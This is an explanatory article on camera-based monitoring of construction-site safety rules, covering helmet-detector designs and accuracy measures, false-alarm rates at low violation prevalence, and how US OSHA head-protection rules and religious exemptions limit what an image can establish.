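# Computer-Vision Monitoring of Construction-Site Safety Rules

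## What site cameras check and how their errors are counted

Computer-vision monitoring of construction safety uses cameras and image-recognition models to check whether people on a building site follow safety rules. The most familiar check is for personal protective equipment (PPE), such as helmets, high-visibility vests and harnesses. Other checks are for missing guardrails, people inside a closed-off zone, or workers too close to a moving excavator. Cameras on masts, cranes or site buildings supply the pictures, a model detects people and objects in them, and software alerts a supervisor when something appears to break a rule.

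One reason to monitor sites with cameras is that a safety officer on foot sees only one part of a site at a time, and the site changes between visits. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Sahraoui, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Houston, describes manual inspection as slow, costly and unable to give continuous oversight, and cites research in which up to 57% of hazards went unrecognised. Even a much lower rate would leave many hazards for cameras to detect.

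Building work is also unusually deadly. In the United States, private construction recorded 1,034 deaths from injuries in 2024, the latest year with official figures, out of 5,070 in all kinds of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries declined in 2024* (2026). That is 20.4%, or about one death in five. Sahraoui gives 20.8% for 2023, but the Bureau's counts for that year (1,075 of 5,283) come to 20.3%, so the thesis seems to use a slightly different tally. The industry's size explains only part of its share of deaths. The trade news site Construction Dive reports 9.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in construction, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) gives a rate of 3.3 for all work.

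The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Safety Stand-Down highlights fall hazards in construction* (2026) shows that falls, slips and trips caused the most construction deaths, 389 of the 1,034, or 37.6% (Sahraoui's figure for 2023 is 38.5%), and that 95.9% of these were falls to a lower level. Transport incidents came next with 244, then harmful substances and environments with 187, and contact with objects or equipment with 161. A site camera could not prevent some of these deaths, such as those from drug and alcohol overdoses, which make up 59.7% of the harmful-substances category across all industries.

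Helmets are hard to match to a single category on this list. *Construction Helmets and Work-related Traumatic Brain Injury* (Trout, Earnest and colleagues, 2022), from the US government's occupational safety research institute, explains that hard hats are mainly meant to protect against falling objects and overhead hazards. Deaths from these hazards are counted in the contact category, along with deaths from trench collapses and from being caught in machinery. In the national figures, objects that fell, flew or swung caused 357 of 756 contact deaths. If the proportion were the same in construction, which it may not be, such objects would account for about 76 of its 1,034 deaths.

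Helmets do matter. Trout and colleagues report that brain injuries accounted for 25% of construction deaths between 2003 and 2010, and that more than half of those came from falls. *CPWR Offers Resources to Help Protect Construction Workers from Head Injuries*, a trade-press notice in Construction Superintendent, reports almost 450 fatal head injuries among construction workers over 2021 and 2022. The institute's researchers have also dropped helmeted manikins from a height of five feet and found that the helmets protected well, with newer designs performing best. But a fall from a roof is much longer, and stopping the fall itself requires other protection, such as guardrails, covered openings and anchored harnesses.

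Helmet checks probably came first because helmets are easier to recognise in a photograph than harnesses. A helmet is a smooth, often brightly coloured shape at the top of a body, while a harness is a few straps, and a clipped hook may differ from a loose one by only a few pixels. Employers also have a legal duty over head protection, which gives the camera a definite thing to check.

### One alert, from camera to correction

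Suppose a worker on the third floor takes off a helmet and puts it down while a camera on the crane mast streams video at 25 frames a second. The software does not need every frame, so it selects perhaps one a second and shrinks it to the size the model accepts. This can leave a distant head only a dozen pixels across.

The model then returns a list of the objects it has found, such as people and helmets, each with its position and a confidence score. A separate rule check, often just a few lines of ordinary code, uses this list to identify possible violations. It checks whether a helmet overlaps the upper part of a person's outline, whether the person is standing where the rule applies rather than sitting in an office with a window, and whether the head has been bare for about five seconds, long enough to rule out a single bad frame. If the results point to a breach, the system saves the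 frame and sends it to a supervisor with the time and the camera's location. The supervisor decides from the picture whether the alert is real and, if it is, radios or walks over. Once the worker puts the helmet back on, the supervisor closes the alert.

Any of these steps can fail while the rest work. Sahraoui lists changing light, reflective materials, clutter and obstructed views as problems with site imagery, all of which cause errors before or inside the model. The rule check can go wrong even when every detection is correct, for instance by matching the helmet on the plasterboard to the head beside it. If nobody opens a correct alert, the worker still has no helmet on. Published accuracy figures usually describe only the model.

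### Object detectors and vision-language models

An object detector is a model that finds objects of fixed, pre-trained categories in an image and draws a box around each. To train one, developers collect images, people draw and label boxes around the objects in them, and training adjusts the model until its boxes come close to the human ones. For each object, the detector outputs a category, the coordinates of a box and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detectors most common in construction research belong to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which are fast enough for live video. A detector can report only the categories it was trained on, so one trained on "person", "helmet" and "vest" cannot report an unguarded edge, even a clearly visible one. A per-rule model is a model, or one of a model's output categories, that developers train to check a single safety rule. Each new rule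 requires more labelled images and more training.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. Sahraoui describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder turns the picture into numbers and feeds them to a large language model. Training on paired images and text teaches the combination to relate one to the other. A user can therefore type a rule and ask whether anyone in the picture is breaking it, so a new rule might need only a new sentence. Zero-shot use gives the model no examples, while few-shot use includes a few in the prompt. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on data from one field. VLMs also carry different risks, because a fluent answer can be wrong, and it may describe a violation without locating the worker.

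### The measures

Researchers score both kinds of model against ground truth, meaning human labels. If the question is whether a worker is bareheaded, there are four possible results. The system flags a bareheaded worker (a true positive, TP) or misses one (a false negative, FN); it flags a helmeted worker (a false positive, FP) or correctly stays silent (a true negative, TN). The common measures are ratios of these counts:

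- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported violations that are real.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real violations that the system reports.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of compliant observations that raise no alarm.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low.

Precision and recall usually trade off against each other. If the system raises alerts at a lower confidence score, it catches more bare heads but usually produces more false alarms.

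Detectors must also put the box in the right place. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around a worker is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 16,000 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Many benchmarks accept an IoU of 0.5 or more. For a distant helmet 10 pixels square, a shift of only 4 pixels gives an IoU of 0.43, and the detection counts as a miss even though a person would call it correct.

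Mean average precision (mAP) combines precision and recall into one number. For each category, the evaluator ranks the predicted boxes by confidence, works down the list, and records precision and recall at each step. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve, and mAP is the mean of these areas over all categories. Some papers calculate mAP at an IoU of 0.5, while others average over a range of stricter thresholds, which gives the same model a lower number. A good mAP can hide poor results in one category, since strong results for "person" offset weak ones for "harness". It also summarises performance across all possible alert thresholds, although a working site has to choose one.

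Error counts also depend on whether the system is scored per image, per worker or per event. If one of five workers in a frame has no helmet, per-image scoring counts a success when the system reports a violation anywhere in the frame, even if it picked the wrong person. Per-worker scoring treats the same frame as five separate decisions. Per-event scoring counts the whole episode once, so a worker who spends ten minutes without a helmet, filmed at one frame a second, produces 600 observations but a single event. A model that flags only a third of those observations has a recall of 33% per observation but still catches the event.

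False alarms accumulate as a camera checks more workers and more frames. If a model wrongly flags 5% of helmeted workers, and its errors are independent, about 23% of frames showing five helmeted workers will contain at least one false alarm. Ten helmeted workers in view for eight hours, at one frame a second, produce 288,000 observations and 14,400 false flags. That is too many for a supervisor to review, so a practical system waits until a violation appears in several frames and merges repeated flags into one alert.

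### Why rare violations make for poor alerts

Even without the repetition, a detector with high recall and specificity can produce many false alerts. Suppose a detector with 95% recall and 95% specificity checks 2,000 observations of workers, 100 of which show a bareheaded worker. It correctly flags 95 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 1,900 helmeted observations, which is another 95, so half of its alerts are wrong.

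If only 1% are bareheaded, the same detector finds 19 of 20 real violations and raises 99 false alarms, so about five alerts in six are wrong.

| Share bareheaded | Real violations | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 95 | 50% | 95% |
| 1% | 20 | 19 | 99 | 16% | 95% |

The last column gives accuracy in the strict sense, the share of all answers that are right. Accuracy alone is nearly useless for judging a monitor of rare violations. It is 95% in every row, but in the bottom row a system that never raised an alert would score 99%.

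With the same detector, a larger share of alerts are false at sites where fewer workers break the rules. If 1% of workers are bareheaded and recall is 95%, specificity must reach about 99% for half the alerts to be real, and about 99.9% for nine in ten. Precision measured on a test collection therefore does not carry over to a site with a different share of violators. Recall and specificity carry over better in principle, but only if the site's images resemble the test images. A difference between a model's training images and those it processes in use, known as distribution shift, can lower both.

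### What researchers have worked on

*Application of Artificial Intelligence in Construction Health and Safety Management* (Gbiengu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent count of research in this area, sorts 181 studies from 2014 to July 2025 by purpose. The most common purpose was predicting or detecting accidents, with 49 studies, followed by PPE detection (36), ergonomics (28), safety inspection (24), fatigue (20), safety behaviour (13) and training (11). The accident studies use pressure-sensing insoles, brain-wave sensors and written accident reports as well as video, so PPE detection is probably the largest use that depends mainly on cameras. Its true share may be larger still, because the search required the words "health and safety" or "safety and health" and would have missed helmet papers presented purely as computer vision.

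Most of the PPE studies deal only with hard hats and vests. Gbiengu and colleagues found little on harnesses, respiratory protection, electrical gloves or boots, and they complain that the field has perfected detection of the most visible items while neglecting those that matter most for preventing deaths. The fall statistics support their complaint, at least for harnesses.

Of the 181 studies, 53% took place in laboratories and 34% on building sites, while the rest combined the two or used existing data and web images. Collecting data on a site doesn't necessarily mean running a system there, and only 12% of the 24 safety-inspection studies, or roughly three, reported actual deployment.

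The review gives a mean accuracy of 91.3% for PPE detection by deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. That figure is hard to interpret because the individual results the review describes use different measures: 72% accuracy on real job sites for a helmet-and-vest model by Nath and colleagues, a mean average precision of 83.89% for a helmet detector by Wu and colleagues, and 96% for precision, recall and F1 in work by Delhi and colleagues. The mix of images also matters. Kolar and colleagues reported 96.5% accuracy for guardrails, but they trained their model on 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative images, a balance few working sites would have.

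The meaning of a study's error rates also depends on what it counts as a detection. Mneymneh and colleagues reported 98.5% precision and 90% recall for hard hats. If that recall is the share of hard hats found, a rule check that flags every person without a detected hard hat would falsely flag 10% of the workers wearing one, or 190 of every 1,900.

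## The United States head-protection rule and what an image can show of it

A bare head on camera is a violation only if some rule requires a helmet in that place. On American building sites, the main rule is section 1926.100 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (29 CFR 1926.100). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, enforces it. OSHA's *Head protection* requires employees to have protective helmets only where there is "a possible danger of head injury" from impact, falling or flying objects, or electric shock and burns.

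The employer must provide a helmet that meets the 1997, 2003 or 2009 edition of Z89.1, the industrial helmet standard of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). For employees exposed to high-voltage shock and burns, the helmet must also meet the standard's section on electrical insulation. OSHA also accepts other head protection if the employer shows that it is at least as effective.

The rule's amendment notes end in July 2012, but the industry standard has changed since. In September, Glass Magazine's *Updated ANSI Standard for Industrial Head Protection Now Available* (2026) announced a new edition, Z89.1-2026. A new ANSI edition does not automatically create a federal duty, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Regulatory Updates in 2027* (2026) explains. In October, the same magazine's *OSHA Says Helmets Must Match Head Hazards and Explains Lock Labels* (2026) still listed the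 1997, 2003 and 2009 editions as the basis for the parallel rule for general industry, which covers factories and warehouses. An industry petition, supported by the American Society of Safety Professionals, asks OSHA to refer to more current editions. Until OSHA does, an employer who buys helmets made to the 2026 edition can probably rely on the "at least as effective" clause.

### What OSHA means by possible danger

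"Possible danger" is the hardest phrase in the rule to turn into software. OSHA has explained it mainly in letters replying to questions. These letters interpret existing duties and cannot create new ones. According to OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation*, they may not apply in states that run their own OSHA-approved programmes, which can have different or additional requirements.

OSHA (1977) told a correspondent in Texas that construction workers need not wear hard hats at all times and that the employer has to judge which of them face a head hazard. The agency added that it had not attempted a "yes-no" chart for the whole industry, because the possible situations "approach infinity in number". OSHA (1983) likewise told a member of Congress that it had no exhaustive guidelines and that the need for a helmet depended on the operation, the worksite and the hazards. Developers of monitoring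 systems therefore have no official list of helmet zones to copy.

When a pipeline crew that worked around backhoes asked whether the duty to wear helmets stopped at some distance from the machines, OSHA (2004) answered that the rule has no such limit. It relied on *Donovan v. Adams Steel Erection*, in which a federal appeals court held that access to a "zone of danger" was enough to support a citation. An employer must therefore determine whether an employee's presence in such a zone is reasonably foreseeable, and if it is, the employee must wear a helmet. Other equipment nearby, such as a crane hoisting materials, can create the duty even if the crew's own machines do not.

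Exposure therefore depends partly on what will happen soon. A photograph may show a worker under open sky who can only get back to the site gate by walking beneath a scaffold.

### A violation as three conditions

The rule and OSHA's enforcement policy can be written as a test. A violation exists when all three of these statements are true:

1. The worker is exposed to a danger that triggers the duty.
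2. The worker does not have adequate head protection against it.
3. No exemption applies.

A detector that outputs "no helmet" addresses only part of the second condition, because it estimates only whether the head is bare. A worker wearing a helmet can still be inadequately protected if the danger is a live cable and the helmet has no electrical insulation. Even an accurate detector trained on "helmet" and "bare head" would miss this case. The detector provides no information about the first and third conditions, so a system that labels every bare head a "violation" assumes that both are true.

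The test also shows who is responsible. The camera picks out a worker, but OSHA issues its citations to employers.

### Four scenes

Suppose a camera records a bareheaded worker eating lunch at a table in a rest area. The closest official guidance is OSHA's *Hard hat requirements for workers on a roof* (2004), a reply to a contractor who described a crew on a one-storey roof with no work overhead and no equipment that could injure a head. The roofers took off their hard hats once they were on the roof and put them back on before coming down. OSHA said it did not require hard hats there, even though the general contractor did. By the same reasoning, the worker at lunch breaks no federal rule if nothing can fall on or strike the table. That may be impossible to check from the picture, because a camera pointed down at the benches does not show whether a crane swings loads above them.

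An excavator operator in an enclosed cab also fails the first condition, or arguably the second, because the cab protects the operator. OSHA wrote to the pipeline crew that a vehicle's cab typically gives more protection from overhead hazards than a hard hat does, so a person sitting in one would generally not need a hard hat. A detector can handle this scene fairly well if its developers add a "cab" category and a few lines of code that ignore heads inside one. This reasoning no longer applies once the operator climbs down, and it may not apply to other machines. When asked whether crane operators in general industry must wear helmets, OSHA (2024) answered that this depends on the employer's assessment of overhead hazards to the operator.

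The third worker is wearing a helmet, but the wrong one or a damaged one. ISEA's *Worker Protections*, from the International Safety Equipment Association, which publishes the helmet standard, sets out the markings:

| Marking | What it means |
|---|---|
| Type I | Tested for blows to the top of the head |
| Type II | Also tested for blows to the sides |
| Type I+ and II+ (new in 2026, optional) | Chin strap required, with extra tests that the helmet stays on; I+ adds off-centre impact tests |
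| Class G | Electrical test at 2,200 volts |
| Class E | Electrical test at 20,000 volts |
| Class C | No electrical protection |

Few of these differences show from outside. *A Hard Hat That Fits the Job* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) warns that two products that look nearly identical may protect against different hazards. A chin strap is visible at close range, but a plain Type II helmet can have one too. Appalachian State University's *Hard Hats in the Workplace* explains that supervisors can find the ANSI designation and the class on a label inside the shell. A camera on a mast cannot read that label while someone is wearing the helmet.

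Wearing the wrong class of helmet can matter legally. OSHA's *Standard Interpretations* lists a 1979 letter whose title accepts Class C helmets on construction projects for protection against falling and flying objects, but not against electrical hazards. The title of a 1980 letter states that bump caps, which are light shells for minor knocks, would not give adequate protection for all exposures in manholes. A bump cap may look like a helmet to a detector. The choice between Type I and Type II is less clear-cut. OSHA stated in a 2026 letter, summarised in *Occupational Health & Safety*'s October report, that top-only helmets may not be enough where an employer's assessment finds a risk of blows to the side of the head. However, the letter interprets the general-industry rule, and the construction rule accepts any helmet that meets one of the listed editions.

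Another construction rule, 29 CFR 1926.95, requires employers to keep protective equipment in reliable condition, but a hairline crack in a helmet will not appear in an image where the worker's head is a dozen pixels across. Fit is only a little easier to see. Washington State has proposed explicitly requiring properly fitting equipment for construction workers (Occupational Health & Safety, *Washington Proposal Would Explicitly Require Properly Fitting PPE for Construction Workers*, 2026).

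Sometimes an image shows how a worker is wearing a hard hat but not whether that complies with the rule. OSHA (1992) told an employer that a hard hat worn back to front did not comply unless the manufacturer certified that way of wearing it. A detector could learn to recognise a backward helmet quite easily, but deciding whether to raise an alert would also require knowing the helmet's make and model.

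The last scene is in Britain, where a Sikh worker wearing a turban walks below a scaffold without a helmet. The worker is exposed and has no helmet, so the first two conditions hold, but the third does not because section 11 of the Employment Act 1989 exempts a Sikh wearing a turban from any legal requirement to wear a safety helmet on a construction site. The Deregulation Act 2015 extended the exemption to most other workplaces. Under the exemption, a worker who suffers a head injury through someone else's negligence can recover damages only for harm that a helmet would not have prevented. The employer still has its other duties, such as stopping objects from falling off the scaffold.

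A model could learn to recognise turbans; without that training, it may well report a worker wearing one as bareheaded. But recognising a turban does not confirm an exemption, because the Act covers Sikhs and an image does not show a person's religion. Software that guessed religion from appearance would be inferring sensitive information about every worker in view. A site would do better to let a supervisor close the alert or let workers register an exemption themselves.

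The American exemption is broader and works differently. OSHA at first exempted employers from citations for workers in two groups, the Old Order Amish and the Sikh Dharma Brotherhood. It cancelled the policy in 1990 after a Supreme Court decision on religious exemptions, then restored it in 1991 and extended it to anyone with a religious objection. Under OSHA's *Exemption for Religious Reason from Wearing Hard Hats* (1994), inspectors do not cite an employer when an employee refuses a hard hat because of personal religious conviction. They can still cite a construction employer who fails to instruct that employee about overhead hazards. The exemption does not require any particular headwear, so an exempt worker may look the same in an image as one who forgot a helmet.

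### Why sites require helmets everywhere

Many sites avoid these questions by requiring a helmet from everyone inside the fence, perhaps with exceptions for offices and cabs. OSHA's standards are minimums, and the agency confirmed in its letter about the roofers that employers may be stricter. OSHA (1993) similarly recommended that a worker on the top level of a scaffold wear a helmet throughout, noting that the worker may not need one there but will need one when moving around the site.

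The legal risks to the employer also favour the stricter rule. In a second letter from 1977, about a company's plant-wide hard-hat programme, OSHA (1977) said it could cite an employer for not requiring helmets where a hazard was obvious, but not for requiring them where there was obviously none. For the grey area between the two, OSHA said it was "more prudent to be protected than to be surprised without protection". Head injuries are also a major cause of death in construction. ISEA attributes 22% of construction deaths in 2024 to injuries inside the skull, though a helmet would not have prevented all of them.

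Requiring helmets everywhere inside the fence is especially helpful for a camera system. Where the camera points is enough to establish that a worker is inside the fence, so the system does not have to assess whether the worker is "exposed to a possible danger of head injury". Supervisors no longer have to argue about whether a particular spot is dangerous, and a worker who keeps the helmet on is already protected when a crane moves. Short rules like this are also easier to test with photographs, as in the ConstructionSite 10k benchmark for general models.

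When a site requires helmets everywhere, without exception, an alert no longer means that someone broke the law, or was even in danger. Suppose a camera system records 200 bareheaded episodes in a week, with no errors. In 120 of them, the worker is somewhere with no head hazard, such as a rest area. In the other 80, the worker is in danger and not exempt. Another 20 workers are also in danger but are wearing helmets that do not protect them against it. Under the site's rule, all 200 alerts are correct, so precision is 100%. Under the federal rule, only 80 of them are violations, so precision is 40%. Recall under the federal rule is 80%, because the system misses the 20 unsuitable helmets.

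If a company reports that cameras cut "violations" by some percentage, but most of the reduction came from people putting helmets on at lunch, the change could have little effect on injuries. A site could distinguish these alerts from those involving overhead hazards by recording where each alert occurred and what was going on overhead.

The stricter rule can also strain relations with workers. In its 1977 letters, OSHA said that where there is no head hazard, helmets are a matter between employer and employee, subject to any labour agreement. The man who asked about the plant-wide programme had got into trouble for not wearing a helmet, and OSHA told him that it had no right to intervene. Automated alerts would make such disputes more frequent if managers used them for discipline. A sensible site would at least tell workers which alerts concern the law and which concern its own policy.

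### What images, video and records can settle

Even a perfect vision model could not apply the federal test from a single image. One frame can show some of the evidence, but the rest appears only in video, in documents or on labels.

| Condition | Visible in one image | Visible only over time | Found in records or on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to danger | A load or scaffold above the worker, if both are in the frame | The worker's usual route; a crane that passes over later | Hazard assessment, lifting plan, electrical permit |
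| Not adequately protected | A bare head; a helmet worn backwards | A helmet that keeps slipping; an earlier blow to it | Type, electrical class, approval for backward wear |
| Not exempt | A turban, which is part of the evidence under British law | Usually nothing | A religious objection that the worker has stated |

Video helps most with exposure. A system that follows people for several days could show that workers leaving the rest area regularly cross beneath the hoist, which helps establish whether their presence there is foreseeable. It could also distinguish between a worker who lifts a helmet to wipe off sweat and one who has left it on a bench. But video cannot show work that has not started, so footage from the morning will not reveal a plan to lift steel over the rest area at two o'clock.

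Records matter most for electrical work. If two electricians at the same switchboard wear matching white helmets, one Class E and the other Class C, both may appear to comply in an image. The permit shows whether the circuit is live, and the labels show which helmet insulates. Software can look up what the regulation requires, but somebody still has to connect the camera system to the permits and keep a list of who has which helmet.

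## Helmet detectors for surveillance video

A camera can check only part of the federal head-protection test, and most research has focused on the easiest part, whether a worker's head is bare. Until about 2018, programmers mostly built helmet detectors around visual features chosen by hand. Xiong and Tang (2021) describe several of these systems in *Pose guided anchoring for detecting proper use of personal protective equipment*. Wu and colleagues (2018) located workers from the directions of the edges in each patch of an image, then identified hard hats by colour. Mneymneh and colleagues (2019) subtracted the static background to find moving people, then applied a colour test to the head area. Other groups found a face first and searched above it for a helmet, which cannot work when the worker's back is to the camera. Colour tests are also unreliable on a cluttered site, where a yellow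 bucket may register as a hard hat.

Deep learning replaced these hand-picked features with ones that a network learns from labelled images.

### Faster R-CNN on distant footage

Fang and colleagues (2018) trained a detector called Faster R-CNN to find workers without helmets in surveillance footage shot from far away. *Visual Detection of Personal Protective Equipment and Safety Gear on Industry Workers* (Karlsson, Strand and colleagues, 2022) reports that Fang's team took more than 100,000 images from recordings at 25 construction sites and randomly selected 81,000 for training. The images covered different weather, distances, postures and times.

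Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A network first turns the image into a grid of numbers that describe shapes and textures. At each position on this grid, a smaller network takes a set of preset boxes of different shapes and sizes, scores how likely each is to contain an object of any kind, and adjusts its edges. The few hundred best boxes go to the second stage, which uses the features inside each one to classify the object and adjust the edges again. Fang and colleagues chose this design because it can detect small objects.

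Precision and recall were above 92% in most conditions and reached 98.4% and 95.9% at short range. *PPE detector*, a later paper on a YOLO-based model, cites precision of about 95.7% and recall of about 94.9% for the same work. The positives are people without helmets, so the figures directly measure how well violations are detected.

The training images were selected at random from the whole pool, so the test images presumably came from the same 25 sites, and often from the same cameras. The results show that the detector could handle new images from those sites, but it may do worse at others.

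The usual complaint about helmet detectors was that they were slow. *Automated non-PPE detection on construction sites using YOLOv10 and transformer architectures* reports a processing time of about 0.2 seconds per image and treats this as a limit on real-time use. This seems a weak objection for helmet detection, because a computer that needs 0.2 seconds per frame can check one frame a second from each of five cameras. The delay matters more when the system has to detect a worker stepping behind a reversing excavator.

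### How YOLO turns an image into boxes

YOLO detectors are faster because they do everything in one stage. As *Fast Personal Protective Equipment Detection for Real Construction Sites Using Deep Learning* explains, a single network processes the full image once and predicts boxes and categories together. Do and Pham (2026), in *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones*, describe the parts of one version, YOLOv8, which they trained on two categories, "helmet" and "no helmet". It works roughly like this:

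1. Software resizes the frame to 640 by 640 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel.
2. Layers of filters, known as the backbone, turn the pixels into progressively coarser grids of numbers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes, such as a dome above a face.
3. The next part, the neck, combines the fine and coarse grids, so that a cell covering only a few pixels also carries information about its surroundings.
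4. The output part makes predictions on three grids, with 80 × 80 cells for small objects, 40 × 40 for medium ones and 20 × 20 for large ones. Each cell proposes a box and gives a score for each category, which makes 8,400 proposals per frame.
5. Software discards the proposals that score below a chosen threshold, then removes duplicates.

Duplicates arise because several neighbouring cells usually respond to the same helmet. Suppose three of them propose boxes with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62, and the second and third boxes overlap the first with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.7. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other box of the same category whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, say 0.5. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box not yet handled. Here it correctly leaves one box. But two workers standing one behind the other may also have boxes with an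 IoU of 0.6, in which case the procedure wrongly deletes one worker's box.

Distant heads are hard to detect because they cover so few grid cells. Each cell of the finest grid is 8 pixels wide, so a head 12 pixels wide spans only about one and a half cells.

Do and Pham's model had its best F1, 0.94, at a score threshold of 0.444, while its precision reached 100% only at 0.911. They report results above 97% for both categories at an IoU of 0.5, but their images were very different from crane-mast footage. They used 7,035 public photographs and 1,254 phone selfies, only 20 of which showed a bare head, and the training images were not very blurry or taken from very far away.

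### Three ways to decide who is bareheaded

After a detector produces a list of boxes, the system must still determine who is wearing what. Nath, Behzadan and Paal (2020), in *Deep learning for site safety*, compared three ways of determining this from an image, for both hard hats and vests. They built all three on YOLOv3 and trained them on about 1,500 images they had collected and labelled themselves.

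One design detects workers, hats and vests separately, then matches them. It matches hard hats to workers with a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests of where the hat's box lies within the worker's box. Karlsson and colleagues report a mean average precision of 63.1% at 13 frames a second for this design. Checking for a hat requires detecting the worker, detecting the hat and matching the two, and any of these steps can fail. If the detector misses a hat, a compliant worker appears bareheaded. Matching a hat to a neighbouring worker may produce the wrong result for both people.

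Another design makes "worker with helmet" its own category, so no matching is needed. It scored best of the three, with a mean average precision of 72.3% at 11 frames a second on a laptop. Its typical error is to confuse the categories, because workers with and without helmets look the same from the neck down. The number of categories also doubles with each added kind of equipment. Two kinds give four combinations, and the five kinds that Karlsson and colleagues wanted to check would give 32.

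The remaining design detects each worker, crops that part of the image and passes the crop to a separate classifier. The classifier doesn't have to process the rest of the site, but it has to run once for every worker, and a crop may include a neighbour's helmet. If the person detector misses a worker, the classifier never checks that worker for a helmet.

Cropping probably helps with small items. Karlsson and colleagues designed a camera check for an entrance, where people stand still a few metres away. When they cropped each person before looking for equipment, mean average precision rose from 85% to 99% at three metres and from 77% to 89% at five. But they added new training images at the same time, so cropping may account for only part of the gain. Everyone in their test photographs wore every item, so the test measured how often the system found equipment that was there. It provided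 almost no evidence of how often the system would admit someone without safety glasses.

Later papers misreport the figures for Nath and colleagues. A recent review lists 72% "accuracy" for their model, which is evidently the 72.3% mean average precision. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (Sriram, Mokaria and Singh, 2026) gives a figure of more than 85% for the same work.

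A breakdown by category is more useful than either number. Wójcik, Żarski and colleagues (2021), in *Hard hat wearing detection based on head keypoint localization*, report that the matching design had an average precision of 74.3% for workers with hard hats and 63.8% for those without. The design with combined categories had 79.8% and 68.1%. Both designs were 10 to 12 points worse for workers without hard hats, who are the people a supervisor needs to find.

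Combined categories are not necessarily the better design. Wójcik and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger detector and a public collection of 7,035 images. They also added their own method, which locates a point on each worker's head and checks whether it falls inside a helmet's box. The scores below are average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Method | Workers with helmets | Bareheaded workers |
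|---|---|---|
| Head point inside a helmet's box | 71.0% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree on box positions | 69.8% | 63.0% |
| Combined categories | 72.3% | 60.3% |

Combined categories again did best on workers with helmets, but this time they did worst on bareheaded ones. The gaps are small, and the head-point method's one-point lead over the decision tree could easily be chance. But when Wójcik and colleagues ran the decision tree from Nath and colleagues unchanged with the new detector and images, its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 69.1% to 80.6%. For ordinary scenes, the detector and the images therefore seem to matter far more than the matching rule.

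Detectors also depend on accurate labels. In the images that Nath and colleagues released, Wójcik and colleagues found a person labeled as bareheaded who was visible only from the waist down. A model trained on such labels learns to report violations that aren't visible in the image. The head-point method instead makes no decision about a person when it finds no head, although it sometimes placed a head point on people whose heads were out of view.

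### A helmet on the head and a helmet in the hand

Matching rules differ most in unusual scenes, and the standard example is a worker carrying a helmet. Suppose a detector's box around a standing worker runs from 100 to 200 pixels across and from 50 to 350 pixels down, measured from the image's top left corner. The worker's head point is 150 pixels across and 65 down.

If the worker is wearing the helmet, its box might run from 128 to 172 across and from 45 to 80 down. If the worker is carrying it at the hip, those ranges might be 150 to 190 and 210 to 245. The carried helmet lies entirely inside the worker's box, so a rule that accepts any overlapping helmet wrongly counts it as worn. Xiong and Tang criticise earlier systems for this error. Sriram and colleagues assign each helmet to the worker whose box contains its centre, which helps in a crowd but makes the same error here. However,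 their system passes its results to a vision-language model for a further check.

A simple improvement is to accept only helmets in the top third of the worker's box, which in this example ends 150 pixels down. This rejects the carried helmet, but it also rejects a properly worn one, causing a false alarm, when the worker bends to lift a block and their head drops to knee height.

The method Wójcik and colleagues propose avoids both errors. It first labels every person with a detected head as bareheaded. For each person, it then checks the helmets one by one, and if the head point lies inside a helmet's box, it changes the label to "wearing a helmet" and moves on to the next person. In the example, the head point at 150 across and 65 down is inside the worn helmet's box and far above the carried one. If the worker bends over, the head point moves with the head.

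This rule still treats a three-dimensional scene as flat. Suppose a helmeted worker stands close to the camera and a bareheaded one stands 40 metres behind, partly visible just past the rim of the nearer helmet. The distant head point can fall inside the large helmet box, so the rule counts both workers as protected. Wójcik and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot handle large differences in scale between a person and a helmet. Comparing the helmet's width with the worker's height would probably catch most such cases, but not a helmet hanging on a hook directly behind a bare head.

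Crowds are difficult for every camera-based method. Xiong and Tang replace the worker's box with a skeleton of body points, which separates people better when they partly hide one another, and classify only the small area where a helmet should be. López (2025) combines body points with distances, so that one misplaced point matters less, and removes duplicate detections, but still describes overlapping workers as a challenge for many current methods. Li and colleagues (2017) avoid this problem by putting pressure sensors in the helmet's sweatband, which can detect directly whether the helmet is on a head. Xiong and Tang object that wearable sensors are uncomfortable over a long shift and add cost.

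### The 2026 study of helmets and head location

In October, *Scientific Reports* published a study of a system that combines helmet detection with head location. Occupational Health & Safety's *AI System Targets Real-Time Safety Helmet Compliance Monitoring* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.961, a speed of 110.7 frames a second, and up to 67% fewer "false compliance alarms" than YOLO alone. Since the system is meant to tell worn helmets from unworn ones, these alarms are most likely cases in which the software wrongly classes someone as complying.

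*A Lightweight Safety Helmet Compliance Detection via Multimodal Fusion*, a short conference paper by Ryu, Akhtamov and colleagues (2026), describes a system that is also based on YOLO11, takes the same approach and runs at exactly the same speed. It is probably an earlier version of the same work. A shared network feeds two branches, one that finds helmets and one that finds the nose, eyes and ears. Sharing the network explains much of the speed, because the system does not have to process each image twice.

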